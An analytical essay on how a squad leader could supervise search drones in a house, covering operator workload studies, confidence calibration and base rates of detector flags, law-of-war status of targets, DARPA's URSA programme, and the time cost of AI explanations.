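Researchers measure how hard the work is separately from how long it keeps somebody busy. They usually use a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, how well they think they did, how much effort it took and how frustrated they felt. The original version weights the six ratings by how much each mattered to the person, but many researchers leave the weights out.

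The questionnaire is cheap and needs no equipment. But as *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) points out, people fill it in afterwards, so it cannot be used to detect during a mission that a commander is overloaded. Some researchers therefore estimate workload from heart rate, the variation between heartbeats, breathing, pupil size or the electrical activity of the brain. A program learns which patterns go with harder tasks, then produces a new estimate every few seconds without interrupting anyone. The weakness of this method is that fear and physical effort also raise the heart rate, and a squad leader clearing a house experiences both.

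Neither method measures whether the person is doing the job well. Someone who has missed an alert may feel relaxed. Performance also tends to suffer when there is too little to do, because people get bored and stop paying attention.

### One commander and a hundred robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their evidence comes from the last field exercise of OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that developed swarms for fighting in cities. In November 2021, two commanders took turns directing a swarm of small flying and ground robots in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. On most of the main days, a commander had between 80 and 90 physical robots. One commander deployed more than 100 robots alone, but those totals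 include simulated robots, which the commander directed in the same way as the physical ones.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw a three-dimensional model of the town with the robots in it. The team had written plans for much of the mission beforehand, and the commander started them with a signal. For anything else, the commander could point at a building and order a survey, and the software chose suitable robots nearby. The robots planned their own routes, and flying robots with low batteries returned by themselves.

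Group commands explain most of the difference from the single-digit fan-outs above. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, who built a rival swarm for the same programme, explain in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) that the operator's work grows with the number of robots if each one needs its own instructions. They cite earlier research that put the limit at eight to twelve robots. Adding robots to a group that responds to a single command adds little work.

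Adams and colleagues fitted the commanders with a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heartbeat, breathing and posture, and placed a noise meter on the table. Software used these readings to estimate each commander's overall workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 reached that level. That is 3.1 percent (the paper prints 3.2), or about half an hour of overload in 17 hours.

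That average includes many easy stretches. On one rainy day the commanders worked in a hotel conference room with only simulated robots, and on other days they spent long periods waiting for a failed radio network to restart. Overload was much more common when the pace was high. On the day DARPA's guests came to watch, the commander had to launch every working robot at once and keep as many moving as possible, and 16.2 percent of the estimates from the first 35 minutes showed overload. The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds. It came the next day, while the commander was trying to get the system working after network failures.

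The workload estimates are also unreliable. No eye tracker fitted under the headset, so the estimate of visual workload came from a model of a different task, in which one person supervised one aircraft, although one of the commanders thought looking was the largest part of the work. The noise meter broke down on every shift. Stress also seems to have distorted some results. The commander on the guests' day reported the highest possible stress before the shift began, and the software then estimated a heavy physical workload even though the commander was barely moving.

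Both commanders had helped to build the system and used it for three to eight hours a week. Even so, one felt overloaded when they could not trust the software to choose robots and had to pick them one at a time. The same commander described "flying blind" when reports of the robots' positions arrived at least half a minute late. A squad leader would face both problems in a house where walls weaken the radio signal and it matters which drone goes through which door.

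Other people also helped the commanders by changing batteries, watching for accidents and passing on messages. In the rival team, one user controlled 174 robots, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, but Taranta and colleagues had divided the human work into five roles after finding out how much one person could handle. Their "swarm commander" made the plan but did not control the robots, and a "swarm operator" turned the plan into commands. A third person managed the network and dealt with the robots' faults. A sergeant who already leads eight soldiers would need at least a swarm operator.

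The biggest difference from the example house is that the robots had to recognise printed codes, not people and objects. DARPA had put up square codes around the town, each standing for something such as a hostile fighter, a non-combatant or a bomb. A robot read the code and looked up its meaning in a table. This was a sensible way to test large swarms without first solving image recognition, but once a code was read correctly, no commander had to judge whether, for example, a man was holding a rifle or a broom. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that software with more recognition errors could increase the workload.

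The commanders also did not have to watch video. The team had tried live feeds in earlier exercises and found them of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was scarce and robots kept dropping out of contact. Inside buildings the robots lost contact altogether, so live feeds were not feasible. The exercise is good evidence that a well-trained person can send a hundred robots around a town, but it is almost no evidence about whether that person could check target labels in a bedroom.

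### Watching video during a building search

A small experiment with police officers, who also search buildings for armed people and often do so alone, comes closer to the squad leader's problem. In *Human-Robot Interaction with Drones and Drone Swarms in Law Enforcement Clearing Operations* (2019), Stone, Schnieders and colleagues had 14 officers clear a one-storey building twice, once alone and once with a drone. The officer told the drone's operator which room to send it into. The drone scanned the room for up to 40 seconds, the operator reported whether there was a target and on which side, and then the officer went in.

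The officers took 215.6 seconds on average with the drone, compared with 109.5 seconds without it. They spent some of the extra time passing messages back and forth and some getting the drone through narrow doorways. But they seemed to miss fewer people with the drone. Out of nine chances in each condition to find an armed attacker or a civilian, they missed one with the drone and three without it. They also rated their information higher with the drone, at 6.36 out of 7 compared with 5.29.

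The time figures are convincing because every officer was slower with the drone. The figures for missed people are not convincing, because a gap at least this large would appear by chance in more than half of such experiments even if the drone made no difference. Officers also worked alone without the drone but had a second person watching a camera when they used it, so some of any benefit may have come from that person.

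The paper is inconsistent about time pressure. According to its discussion, the drone increased time pressure, but in the results the officers rated it at 8.14 with the drone and 10.14 without. The lower rating makes sense, because an officer who knows what is behind the door has less reason to hurry. The discussion also describes clearing as more efficient, which is hard to reconcile with a search that took twice as long.

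The doubled search time matters less if the officer spends it in a safe place. A soldier is in danger between being seen and knowing what is in the room, and a drone that goes first can shorten that period even though it lengthens the whole search. But a longer search also gives people further inside the building more time to hide, flee or prepare an ambush.

Using several drones at once might make up the lost time, but then somebody has to watch several videos. Stone's group tested this with recorded footage, and *Assessment of Human and Multiple UAVs Interaction in Police Clearing Operations* (Xu, 2020) describes the test more fully. Ten officers each watched four recordings of searches in a building they knew, two from a single drone and two from three drones at once. Half of the officers saw the three feeds on one monitor, and the other half on three. They marked on a floor plan where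 they had seen a target, if there was one.

The officers were right in 35 of 40 runs. Half of the runs contained a target, and all five mistakes came in those 20 runs. The officers placed 15 targets correctly, put four in the wrong room and missed one. In these runs, they made two mistakes in ten with a single feed, one in five with three feeds on one monitor, and two in five, including the missed target, with three monitors.

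Officers found three feeds on one monitor more mentally demanding than a single feed. With three monitors, the increase in mental demand was too small to distinguish from chance, but one officer missed a target. Xu therefore recommends the single monitor, even though it felt harder. The evidence for this recommendation is very weak, because each group had only five officers and one person's lapse decided the ranking. The errors in which officers placed a target in the wrong room may be more informative. The drones could not report their own positions, so officers had to track each one from the video alone. For a squad, placing an armed man in the wrong room can be as dangerous as missing him, because soldiers will enter the room he is actually in expecting it to be safe. A map showing each drone's position might prevent more errors than a better arrangement of screens.

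The test was also easier than a real search. The officers sat in front of screens, had no colleagues to direct and did not have to decide whether to use force. One said in an interview that a second officer would be better than a drone, but a drone with an operator would be better than being alone.

Software that scans the video feeds can raise the limit. In *Using drone swarms with manoeuvre units*, Halsør, Bentsen and colleagues (2024) simulated battles with up to 40 drones at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, using the same control screen as for the institute's real drones. When a drone detected something, it alerted the operator, who looked at the picture and confirmed or rejected the detection. One operator could usually manage the swarm, but had difficulty when the commander gave it several tasks at once. The researchers estimated that an operator could handle about five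 drones without automatic recognition.

Civilians and false alarms, such as warm spots in the terrain, slowed the Norwegian operators down. They sometimes had to look at a place from several angles to reject a false alarm. At least once, an operator became so absorbed in sorting out the detections in one area that he missed important events in others. Cummings and Mitchell had found such unnoticed waiting to be the largest source of delay, and a house where nine of twelve people are not fighters would cause a lot of it.

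The commander in these simulations was usually a separate person from the swarm's operator. Halsør and colleagues concluded that platoon commanders should not watch the video at all, because it takes their attention and adds little. They would do better with a map of where the drones have looked and what they have found. The firefighters' "drone officer" did the operator's job for an incident commander. This arrangement is sensible, but a commander who approves an attack based on a mark on a map depends entirely on the operator's judgement of the video. The simulations also took place outdoors, over distances of kilometres, where a commander usually has time for the extra handover.

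### When the number of drones changes

The number of drones in a squad will not stay at six, because batteries run down, drones crash, and replacements arrive. The Norwegian researchers noticed that operators coped well at the start of a scenario, when they had time to place the drones carefully, but that things became chaotic later, as drones left to recharge and others took over. The enemy found it easiest to approach unseen during these handovers.

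Hunt and colleagues tested the effect of changing the number of drones on 34 people recruited online. Each participant watched a series of seven-second clips in which 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours flew across a map. In each clip one drone disappeared, and the participant had to report its colour and then rate the workload from 1 to 7. The researchers compared clips in which the swarm size had changed from the previous clip with clips in which it had stayed the same.

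When the swarm shrank by two drones, people tended to rate the workload as high as or higher than if it had been that size all along, as though some of the earlier strain remained. When it grew by two, they tended to rate it the same or lower. These small changes had little effect on accuracy. After jumps of eight drones or more, the pattern in the workload ratings faded, but accuracy began to fall when the swarm grew and rise when it shrank. Participants said that big increases were stressful and that they had felt panicked.

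The researchers think that a large change shocks people into a mental reset, and suggest that designers could use one deliberately to clear away leftover strain. This goes well beyond the evidence. They had predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from its usual level, and they count the prediction as confirmed even though the differences in workload shrank. That result might reflect a reset, or the effect might be too small to detect with the 18 people who saw the large jumps. The drop in accuracy after large increases is a better reason for caution, since missing a person is more serious than leaving an operator tired.

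Hunt and colleagues note that software can do most of this kind of monitoring, and that a real operator would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. Their participants also made no life-or-death decisions. Still, the results fit the common-sense advice against giving a supervisor many new drones at once.

In the house, the squad leader could send in three drones, deal with their first alerts and then send in the other three. This would avoid the worst case, in which six alerts arrive together and the last waits 40 seconds. Later waits would be shorter only if the first three drones then raised fewer alerts, for instance because the people they had found stayed still. The people in the other three rooms would also hear the first drones, which would give a family time to hide or a fighter time to pick up a gun.

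## What a machine's label is worth

When a drone reports an "armed person" in the back bedroom, the squad leader needs to know how often such reports are wrong. The software attaches a score to each label, such as "armed person, 84 percent", but the score often differs from the percentage of such labels that are correct. That percentage depends on conditions the score may not reflect, such as the dust in the air and how many people in the house are armed.

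### From pixels to a score

A digital image is a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel, giving the strength of red, green and blue. Most image classifiers are neural networks, programs that pass these numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones to combinations of them, such as a long dark shape next to a hand. Developers train a network by showing it many pictures that people have labelled and adjusting the arithmetic so that its labels match theirs more often. A search drone needs a detector, which also draws a box around each object it labels.

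The last layer gives every possible label a raw score, which can be any number. A function called softmax then converts the raw scores into values between zero and one that add up to one:

score = exp(*z*) / (sum of exp(*z*) over all the labels),

where *z* is a label's raw score and exp(*z*) is 2.718 raised to the power *z*. Suppose the man in the bedroom gets raw scores of 3 for "armed person", 1 for "unarmed person" and 0 for "nobody". Softmax turns these into 84, 11 and 4 percent.

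These values look like probabilities, but *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) explains that they may not match how often the labels are right. In one of its examples, a network that looked for vehicles in images was overconfident, giving scores too close to zero and one. Softmax also must divide the full 100 percent among the labels the developers provided. If the man is holding a curtain rod and the training pictures contained none, "armed person" may still get most of that 100 percent.

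Engineers call a classifier calibrated when its scores match how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a detector whose labels are correct about 80 percent of the time when their score is 0.8. Developers can test calibration on labelled pictures kept out of training, then correct the scores. One common correction, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by the same number before softmax. Dividing the bedroom scores by two would lower "armed person" from 84 to 63 percent. It would still be the top label, so the correction makes the confidence more realistic but doesn't make the labels more accurate.

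The people who labelled the pictures may also have disagreed. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes "hard" labels, which record one answer for each picture, from "soft" labels, which record the share of labellers who gave each answer. Suppose six out of ten labellers saw a rifle in a dim picture and four saw a broom. A hard label records only "rifle", so a network that gave "rifle" a score of 99 percent would seem to have done well. A squad leader who saw that score would not know that four of the ten labellers had seen a broom.

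### Darkness, dust and unfamiliar rooms

Developers can measure calibration only on the pictures they have, and a squad's pictures will often be different. Drawn curtains may darken the room, a forced door can fill the hall with plaster dust, and a moving drone blurs its video. A bed may hide a man from the chest down, and a rifle pointing straight at the camera covers only a few dark pixels.

In a civilian test reported in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026), a network that predicted safety from camera images became much worse at separating safe cases from unsafe ones when the images were blurred or dark. The test used AUROC, the chance that the network correctly ranks a randomly chosen safe case against a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The network scored 0.944 in familiar conditions, 0.774 with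 blurred images and 0.676 in darkness, where it lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The network was not detecting rifles, so these scores do not carry over to a weapon detector, but an indoor drone also has to cope with dim light and blur.

The confidence scores may not reflect the decline. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* reports that a detector in an unfamiliar setting can become overconfident or underconfident, and that the error can differ between kinds of object and between large and small ones. A fixed correction, such as taking 20 points off every score in the dark, therefore won't work. Proper recalibration requires labelled images from the new setting, which a squad outside an unfamiliar house does not have. The safety-prediction researchers instead measured how unusual each image looked and adjusted the confidence accordingly. This reduced the average gap between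 confidence and results in the altered conditions from about 16 percentage points to about 12.

Better scores would not help a detector see the rifle. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes two studies of detectors on street scenes. In one, recalibration improved the scores in fog, but the detector still became worse at locating objects. In the other, a detector trained on one set of pictures and tested on another erred mainly by missing objects. Both studies used familiar pictures to set the threshold, the score above which the detector reports an object, and a threshold set that way does not guarantee how many objects the detector will miss in unfamiliar ones. If weapon detectors fail the same way, in dust they will miss an armed man more often than they report one who isn't there, and a squad leader should not take a lack of alerts from a dusty room as a sign that it is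 safe.

A single accuracy figure can hide the conditions in which a machine fails. In an article for Brookings, Motley describes an operator who is told that her machine is 90 percent accurate. Suppose the developers tested it on 90 clear pictures and 10 smoky ones, and it got every clear picture right and every smoky one wrong. The 90 percent figure is correct, but the machine is useless in a house full of smoke. Motley adds that developers cannot test every combination of conditions, and that luck can conceal a failure. In her example, software picks the wrong building for an air strike, but that building also contains enemy fighters, so the operators may never discover the error.

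Some figures for military software show a similar drop. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank about 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for the software of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding targets in drone and satellite images. In snow, the software's accuracy fell to 30 percent or less. Image recognition has improved since then, so the gap between soldiers and software may have closed. But tanks are probably easier to identify than pistols, because they are much bigger and harder to hide.

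### How many flags are right

Suppose the software in the example house works well. It flags 90 percent of the fighters as "armed person", and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else. With three fighters and nine other people, it will flag an average of 2.7 fighters and 0.9 others. Of those 3.6 flags, 2.7 are right, which is 75 percent. In general,

share of flags that are right = *dF*/(*dF* + *aN*),

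where *F* is the number of fighters, *N* the number of other people, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate.

When the same software flags someone as a fighter, it is more likely to be wrong in a house where a smaller share of the people are fighters, because there are more people to flag wrongly and fewer to flag correctly. Statisticians call this share the base rate.

| House with twelve people | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are right |
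|---|---|---|---|
| Three fighters | 2.7 | 0.9 | 75% |
| One fighter | 0.9 | 1.1 | 45% |
| No fighters | 0 | 1.2 | 0% |
| Three fighters, bad light (60% detected, 30% false alarms) | 1.8 | 2.7 | 40% |

The squad leader doesn't know which row of the table describes the house. A flag that is credible in a fighters' hideout is more likely wrong than right in a home with a single fighter, though the picture and the score may be identical. The worth of each label therefore depends partly on what the squad knows about the house before it arrives. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but leave more fighters unflagged.

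If the software's errors are independent, it has a 61 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁹) of wrongly flagging at least one of the nine people who are not fighters, and a 27 percent chance of missing at least one of the three fighters. So a squad with quite good software should expect a wrong flag in most houses like this one.

Errors will often not be independent, since the same dust or bad light can affect several rooms. In the extreme case, the software would be right about all nine people nine times out of ten and wrong about all nine the tenth time. The average number of wrong flags would still be 0.9, but they would come all at once, making a house seem full of fighters. Repeated pictures can also share errors. A camera may take 30 pictures a second, but if the first shows a man from a bad angle, another 29 from the same angle add little information.

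### A rifle in the picture and a fighter in law

The calculation so far has treated armed people and fighters as the same people. Suppose one of the nine others is a householder who has picked up a rifle because he heard the door break. The software will probably flag him, and the label "armed person" will be correct. It now flags an average of 4.4 people, of whom 2.7, or 61 percent, are fighters. Even a perfect weapon detector would flag the householder along with the three fighters, so better image recognition cannot raise the share of fighters among those flagged above 75 percent.

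The law of war protects people according to what they are and what they are doing. Soldiers may attack enemy fighters but not civilians, unless those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. They also may not attack anyone who is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight because of wounds, surrender or capture. *Targeting people* (2019), by Article 36, a British organisation that works on limiting weapons, adds that when in doubt, soldiers must presume a person is protected, and notes that lawyers still dispute how some of these rules apply in practice.

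A person's status can change before the label does. Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* quotes Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross, who points out that a combatant may surrender or be wounded, and that civilians may enter the area, after a weapon has started operating. If the man in the bedroom puts his rifle on the bed and raises his hands while the squad leader is looking at the kitchen, the screen may still label him "armed person".

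To judge the status of a person in a picture, a soldier needs to know what happened before it was taken and what happens next. Ray Ramos, who commanded US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, gives two examples in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at an upstairs window might be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. The picture might look the same in each case. The difference lies in whether the child runs when called, whether there is washing on the line every morning, and whether somebody fired from that window a minute ago.

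Even a correct object label does not show whether the object is a lawful target or who is near it. On 6 July 2026, for example, a Russian drone flew toward a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, people had chosen the petrol station and the drone's software selected the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks. The drone exploded before it got there and killed three civilians, though the software may have recognised its object correctly. Moffett (2026) writes in *Faster, not wiser* that the civilians were running for shelter and that the software had been searching for fuel canisters. Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime.

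Two years earlier, ten autonomous drones had killed at least two soldiers in a field near Bakhmut. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes the drones' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, as saying of the selected area that "we know everything will be dead". In such an attack, the people who choose the area have in effect judged the status of everyone in it. They may be able to do that for a stretch of front line that civilians have left, but they can't for a house with a family in it.

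Legal scholars disagree about whether software could ever make such judgements itself. Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) challenges the argument that machines can never comply with the law of war because they lack human understanding and compassion. A reply, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), argues that the law was written around human abilities and limits, so critics are right to doubt that machines will fit into it. This dispute matters less for the man in the bedroom, because one dim picture does not contain enough information for software or a human lawyer to settle his status. A soldier at the door can do better, mainly by shouting at him and seeing what he does.

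### DARPA's attempt to make people reveal their intentions

DARPA, the agency behind the OFFSET swarm trials, tried to give drones a similar ability. In 2018 it introduced URSA (Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy), a programme to find hostile people in cities before soldiers met them. Route Fifty's *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior* (2018) explains that, unlike ordinary surveillance, the system would measure how people responded to natural events or to stimuli it had created, to infer their intentions. DARPA's *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy* specifies that humans would make the final decision on whether to escalate.

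In Nextgov/FCW's *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?*, Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, who managed the programme, explains the idea with the example of a van approaching a military checkpoint at 55 miles an hour. Soldiers have about 15 seconds to work out whether it is full of explosives or children, and the van looks the same from outside either way. So they put out a stop sign, then fire a flare or warning shots, and learn something from the driver's response each time. URSA's drones might do the same for people on foot. A drone could announce that US forces were coming and advise everyone to go indoors. If somebody stayed outside, it might shine a laser on the ground to check that the person had noticed, or play a popping sound, to which fighters and civilians might react differently.

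A prompt helps only to the extent that fighters and civilians respond to it differently. Suppose a drone in the example house tells everyone to come out, and 80 percent of fighters and 40 percent of the others ignore it. On average, 2.4 fighters and 3.6 others stay inside. Fighters are then 40 percent of those who stay, compared with 25 percent of everyone in the house. If a second prompt worked equally well and independently of the first, 57 percent of those who ignored both would be fighters. But somebody who is deaf, or too frightened to move, will ignore the second prompt for the same reason as the first, so each repetition makes an innocent person look more suspicious.

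Root knew about these difficulties but was inconsistent about them. He said that once non-combatants had had every chance to leave, anyone left would have hostile intent. A moment later he said that people might stay outside for good reasons or because they had not heard. He also pointed out that angry suspects under interrogation are often innocent and furious at being there, and that somebody having a bad day might throw a rock at a drone. He worried that the drones could terrorise people and make things worse. There was little data on how people react to drones that confront them, and he was "not convinced that it's going to work".

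Checkpoints are a discouraging precedent. The Sociable reports on a deadly incident at a checkpoint called Hurricane Point, where many civilians were among the casualties even though the guards seem to have followed the escalation procedure. Under that procedure, guards respond more aggressively each time a driver fails to comply, but a driver who misunderstood the first signal may not understand a warning shot any better.

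DARPA gave four companies a combined $22.6 million for URSA's first phase, which was to last 18 months and end with demonstrations, after which about two companies would continue. DARPA involved ethicists before it hired any of the companies, Root told Defense One in *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019). In *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI* (2020), Daniels and Williams, two members of the ethics team at the Institute for Defense Analyses, stressed that URSA was not a weapon. They argued that because the law treats unknown people as civilians, a system that was unsure about someone would have to check with a human operator before doing anything that might harm them, and designers would have to allow time for this. They also warned that there was too little research on how reliably AI recognises certain kinds of human behaviour, the skill URSA most needed.

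An undated DARPA presentation lists URSA among the agency's AI programmes, under the heading "Ethics". DARPA's page on URSA describes the programme's aims but gives no results or end date. DARPA's later ASIMOV programme aimed to define benchmarks for judging the ethics of autonomous systems, which is a different problem from distinguishing a fighter from a frightened resident. A squad leader therefore has no reason, based on the public record, to trust a machine's interpretation of how someone reacts.

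Prompting may still be useful in a house because a loudspeaker message gives people a chance to come out with their hands empty, and each person who does so is one fewer to classify. The message also alerts the fighters that the squad has arrived.

### How often people misidentify each other

People make the same kinds of mistake as software. CNA found that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. In an area with daily attacks, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. After a firefight, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. Because CNA's figure is a share of casualties, comparing soldiers with software that has a 10 percent false-alarm rate would also require knowing how many civilians the soldiers looked at and correctly left alone.

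Experiments can supply that kind of comparison, although nobody in them is in real danger. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), the psychologist Joshua Correll and colleagues had people play a simple video game in which men appeared holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone. Players had less than a second to decide whether to shoot. They wrongly shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men, so their expectations affected what they thought they saw. In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* (2012), Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans tested police officers against suspects who appeared suddenly and either fired or surrendered. When a device could shoot small plastic bullets back at the officers, they shot more of the surrendering suspects, even though they risked only a sting. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on how people and machines identify targets, lists time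 pressure among the biggest problems in uncertain cases. A squad in a bedroom doorway is both afraid and short of time.

Ramos made his own mistake with more time and better information. In August 2009, his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was following his patrol and closing in. His snipers, looking through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized fire, which hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

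Ramos concludes that people must keep the decision to kill, because AI calculates and does not judge. His story supports this poorly, since experienced people made the judgment and got it wrong. He accepts that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. The story is better evidence that agreement between observers can mislead. The radio intercepts had led everyone to expect the enemy, so the snipers and the machine-gunners may all have been ready to see any figure on the ridge as an enemy fighter. If so, their three reports were much weaker evidence than three independent ones.

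### What a second look by a person adds

The same problem determines how much the squad leader can improve on the software. Suppose the squad leader checks every flag in the house with three fighters and approves 95 percent of the flags that are right. If the squad leader has a good view and catches 80 percent of the false alarms, 93 percent of the approved flags are right. If the squad leader has only the dim picture that caused the software's errors and catches 20 percent of the false alarms, 78 percent of the approved flags are right, hardly better than the software's 75 percent.

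| Check on the flags | Fighters approved | Others approved | Approved flags that are right | Chance of approving at least one person who is not a fighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 0.9 | 75% | 61% |
| Catches 80% of false alarms | 2.6 | 0.18 | 93% | 17% |
| Catches 20% of false alarms | 2.6 | 0.72 | 78% | 53% |

The last column again assumes independent errors. With only one fighter in the house, the good check would raise the share of correct flags from 45 to 80 percent. The poor check would raise it only to 49 percent, so a flag that the squad leader had confirmed would still be wrong about half the time.

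Checking also leads to missed fighters, because the squad leader wrongly rejects 5 percent of the correct flags. The number of fighters who go unflagged or unapproved rises from 0.3 to about 0.4 per house. A good check is worth that loss and the squad leader's time, but a bad one is not. Speakers at a hearing in Washington raised the problem of speed (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A squad leader who is rushed, or who trusts the labels too much, will catch fewer false alarms even with a good picture.

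A squad leader checking a machine's label has to check more than the object it identifies. Confirming that a householder is holding a rifle shows that the label is correct, but not whether the householder is a fighter.

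## Why an explanation does not buy time

A squad leader who doubts the label "armed person" may want to know what the software based it on. Researchers in explainable AI are trying to build systems that can explain their labels. A good explanation can reveal a wrong label, and armies have both legal and practical reasons to want such explanations. But somebody has to read the explanation and compare it with the picture, which takes time that the squad leader in the example house may not have.

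### Four kinds of explanation

The table shows four explanations that might accompany the label on the man in the back bedroom.

| Explanation | What the squad leader sees | A mistake it could reveal | A mistake it could leave hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted region | A coloured patch over the part of the picture that most affected the label | The patch covers a coat hook behind the man | The patch covers his hands, but they hold a curtain rod |
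| Confidence score | "Armed person, 58 percent" | The software barely preferred this label to "unarmed person" | The software has never met a curtain rod and scores it 97 percent |
| Similar cases | The three training pictures most like this one | All three show soldiers in open fields | All three show men with rifles in bedrooms, but this man has a crutch |
| Text | "Long dark object held at waist height" | The man's hands are empty | The words fit a broom as well as a rifle |

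One way to produce the highlighting is to cover small parts of the picture in turn and rerun the software each time. The parts that lower the score most when covered get the strongest colour. This shows which parts of the picture the software relied on, but not how it used them to reach a classification. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a program highlighted the evidence for "Siberian husky" in one copy of a dog photograph and the evidence for "transverse flute" in another, and the two copies looked almost the same.

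Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. A faithful explanation can still accompany a wrong label. If the software reports a weapon because of the object in a man's hands, highlighting his hands is a faithful explanation whether he is holding a rifle or a curtain rod. The squad leader still has to look at the object to find out which it is.

### The case for requiring explanations

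Commanders answer for the force their teams use, and it seems unreasonable to hold them responsible for acting on a label that nobody can explain. Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer, makes a legal version of this argument in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. Commanders must ensure that an attack is militarily necessary and that the expected harm to civilians is not out of proportion to its purpose. Crifasi therefore calls it a "legal showstopper" when a targeting method's output cannot be justified. He is inconsistent, since he also recommends deep learning for recognising targets, and the large neural networks it relies on are hard to explain. Applied strictly, his rule would exclude most of the software that labels drone video.

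Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, connects explanations to particular duties under the law of war:

- Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians. An explanation does not make software any better at this, but it can show testers which cues the software responds to.
- Attackers must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Programmers could make a weapon hold fire unless its own explanation met certain conditions.
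- Somebody must be accountable. If an operator has studied a system's explanations in simulated tests and then decided which tasks to give it, investigators can trace a later mistake to that decision.

Salmanowitz adds that explanations could help someone supervising a weapon notice sooner that its analysis was going wrong. Only this benefit depends on a person reading explanations during an attack. She wrote during the first phase of DARPA's Explainable AI programme and made her argument conditional on the programme's success.

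*I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) uses evidence from psychology to dispute an assumption often made by critics of military AI, that a human decision-maker could at least say why he or she fired. In one experiment, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. They gave various reasons, but none mentioned the word pair. In another, people chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and the experimenter sometimes secretly swapped the pictures before asking them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only a quarter of the swaps, and in the other cases they readily explained a choice they had not made.

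Kovite's military example is the 2015 American air attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed about 40 civilians. The aircraft was supposed to attack a similar building nearby. When a crew member asked whether the people outside might be civilians, the soldier directing the attack replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people were hostile. This answer assumed the crew was looking at the right compound, which was the point in doubt. Kovite thinks a machine would be less likely to reason in a circle, and that explainable AI might therefore be easier to correct than a person.

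Software's explanations should be compared with those of real soldiers, who cannot fully account for their own decisions either. But software can also produce circular explanations. If a drone gives "weapon detected" as its reason for the label "armed person", the squad leader has learned nothing new. The crew over Kunduz needed to look again at the building and its location, so an explanation of the original decision would have helped only if it had prompted them to do that.

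### Where the seconds go

The room and the people in it set the time budget. If a drone finds the man in the bedroom when the first soldier is 20 seconds from his door, the squad leader has at most 20 seconds, however well the software explains itself. Five steps have to fit into that time:

1. The squad leader notices the alert.
2. The squad leader finds the picture and looks at it.
3. If there is an explanation, the squad leader reads it and checks it against the picture.
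4. The squad leader decides.
5. The answer reaches the soldiers while they can still act on it.

An explanation adds the third step, but the squad leader still has only 20 seconds. It saves time only if it shortens the other steps by more time than it takes to read. An outline around the man's hands might do that, because the squad leader would not have to search the picture for them. A paragraph of text would have to save much more time because it takes longer to read.

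In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) measured how long people spend on explanations. The 283 people in their analysis each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They first chose on their own, then saw an AI's suggestion and chose again. Some saw only the suggestion. Others also saw which facts about the student had mattered most to it, either highlighted in the data table, in a bar chart or as text. Without an explanation, the second choice took about 4 seconds. Highlighting multiplied that time by 1.9, charts by 3.2 and text by 4.0, although all three contained the same information.

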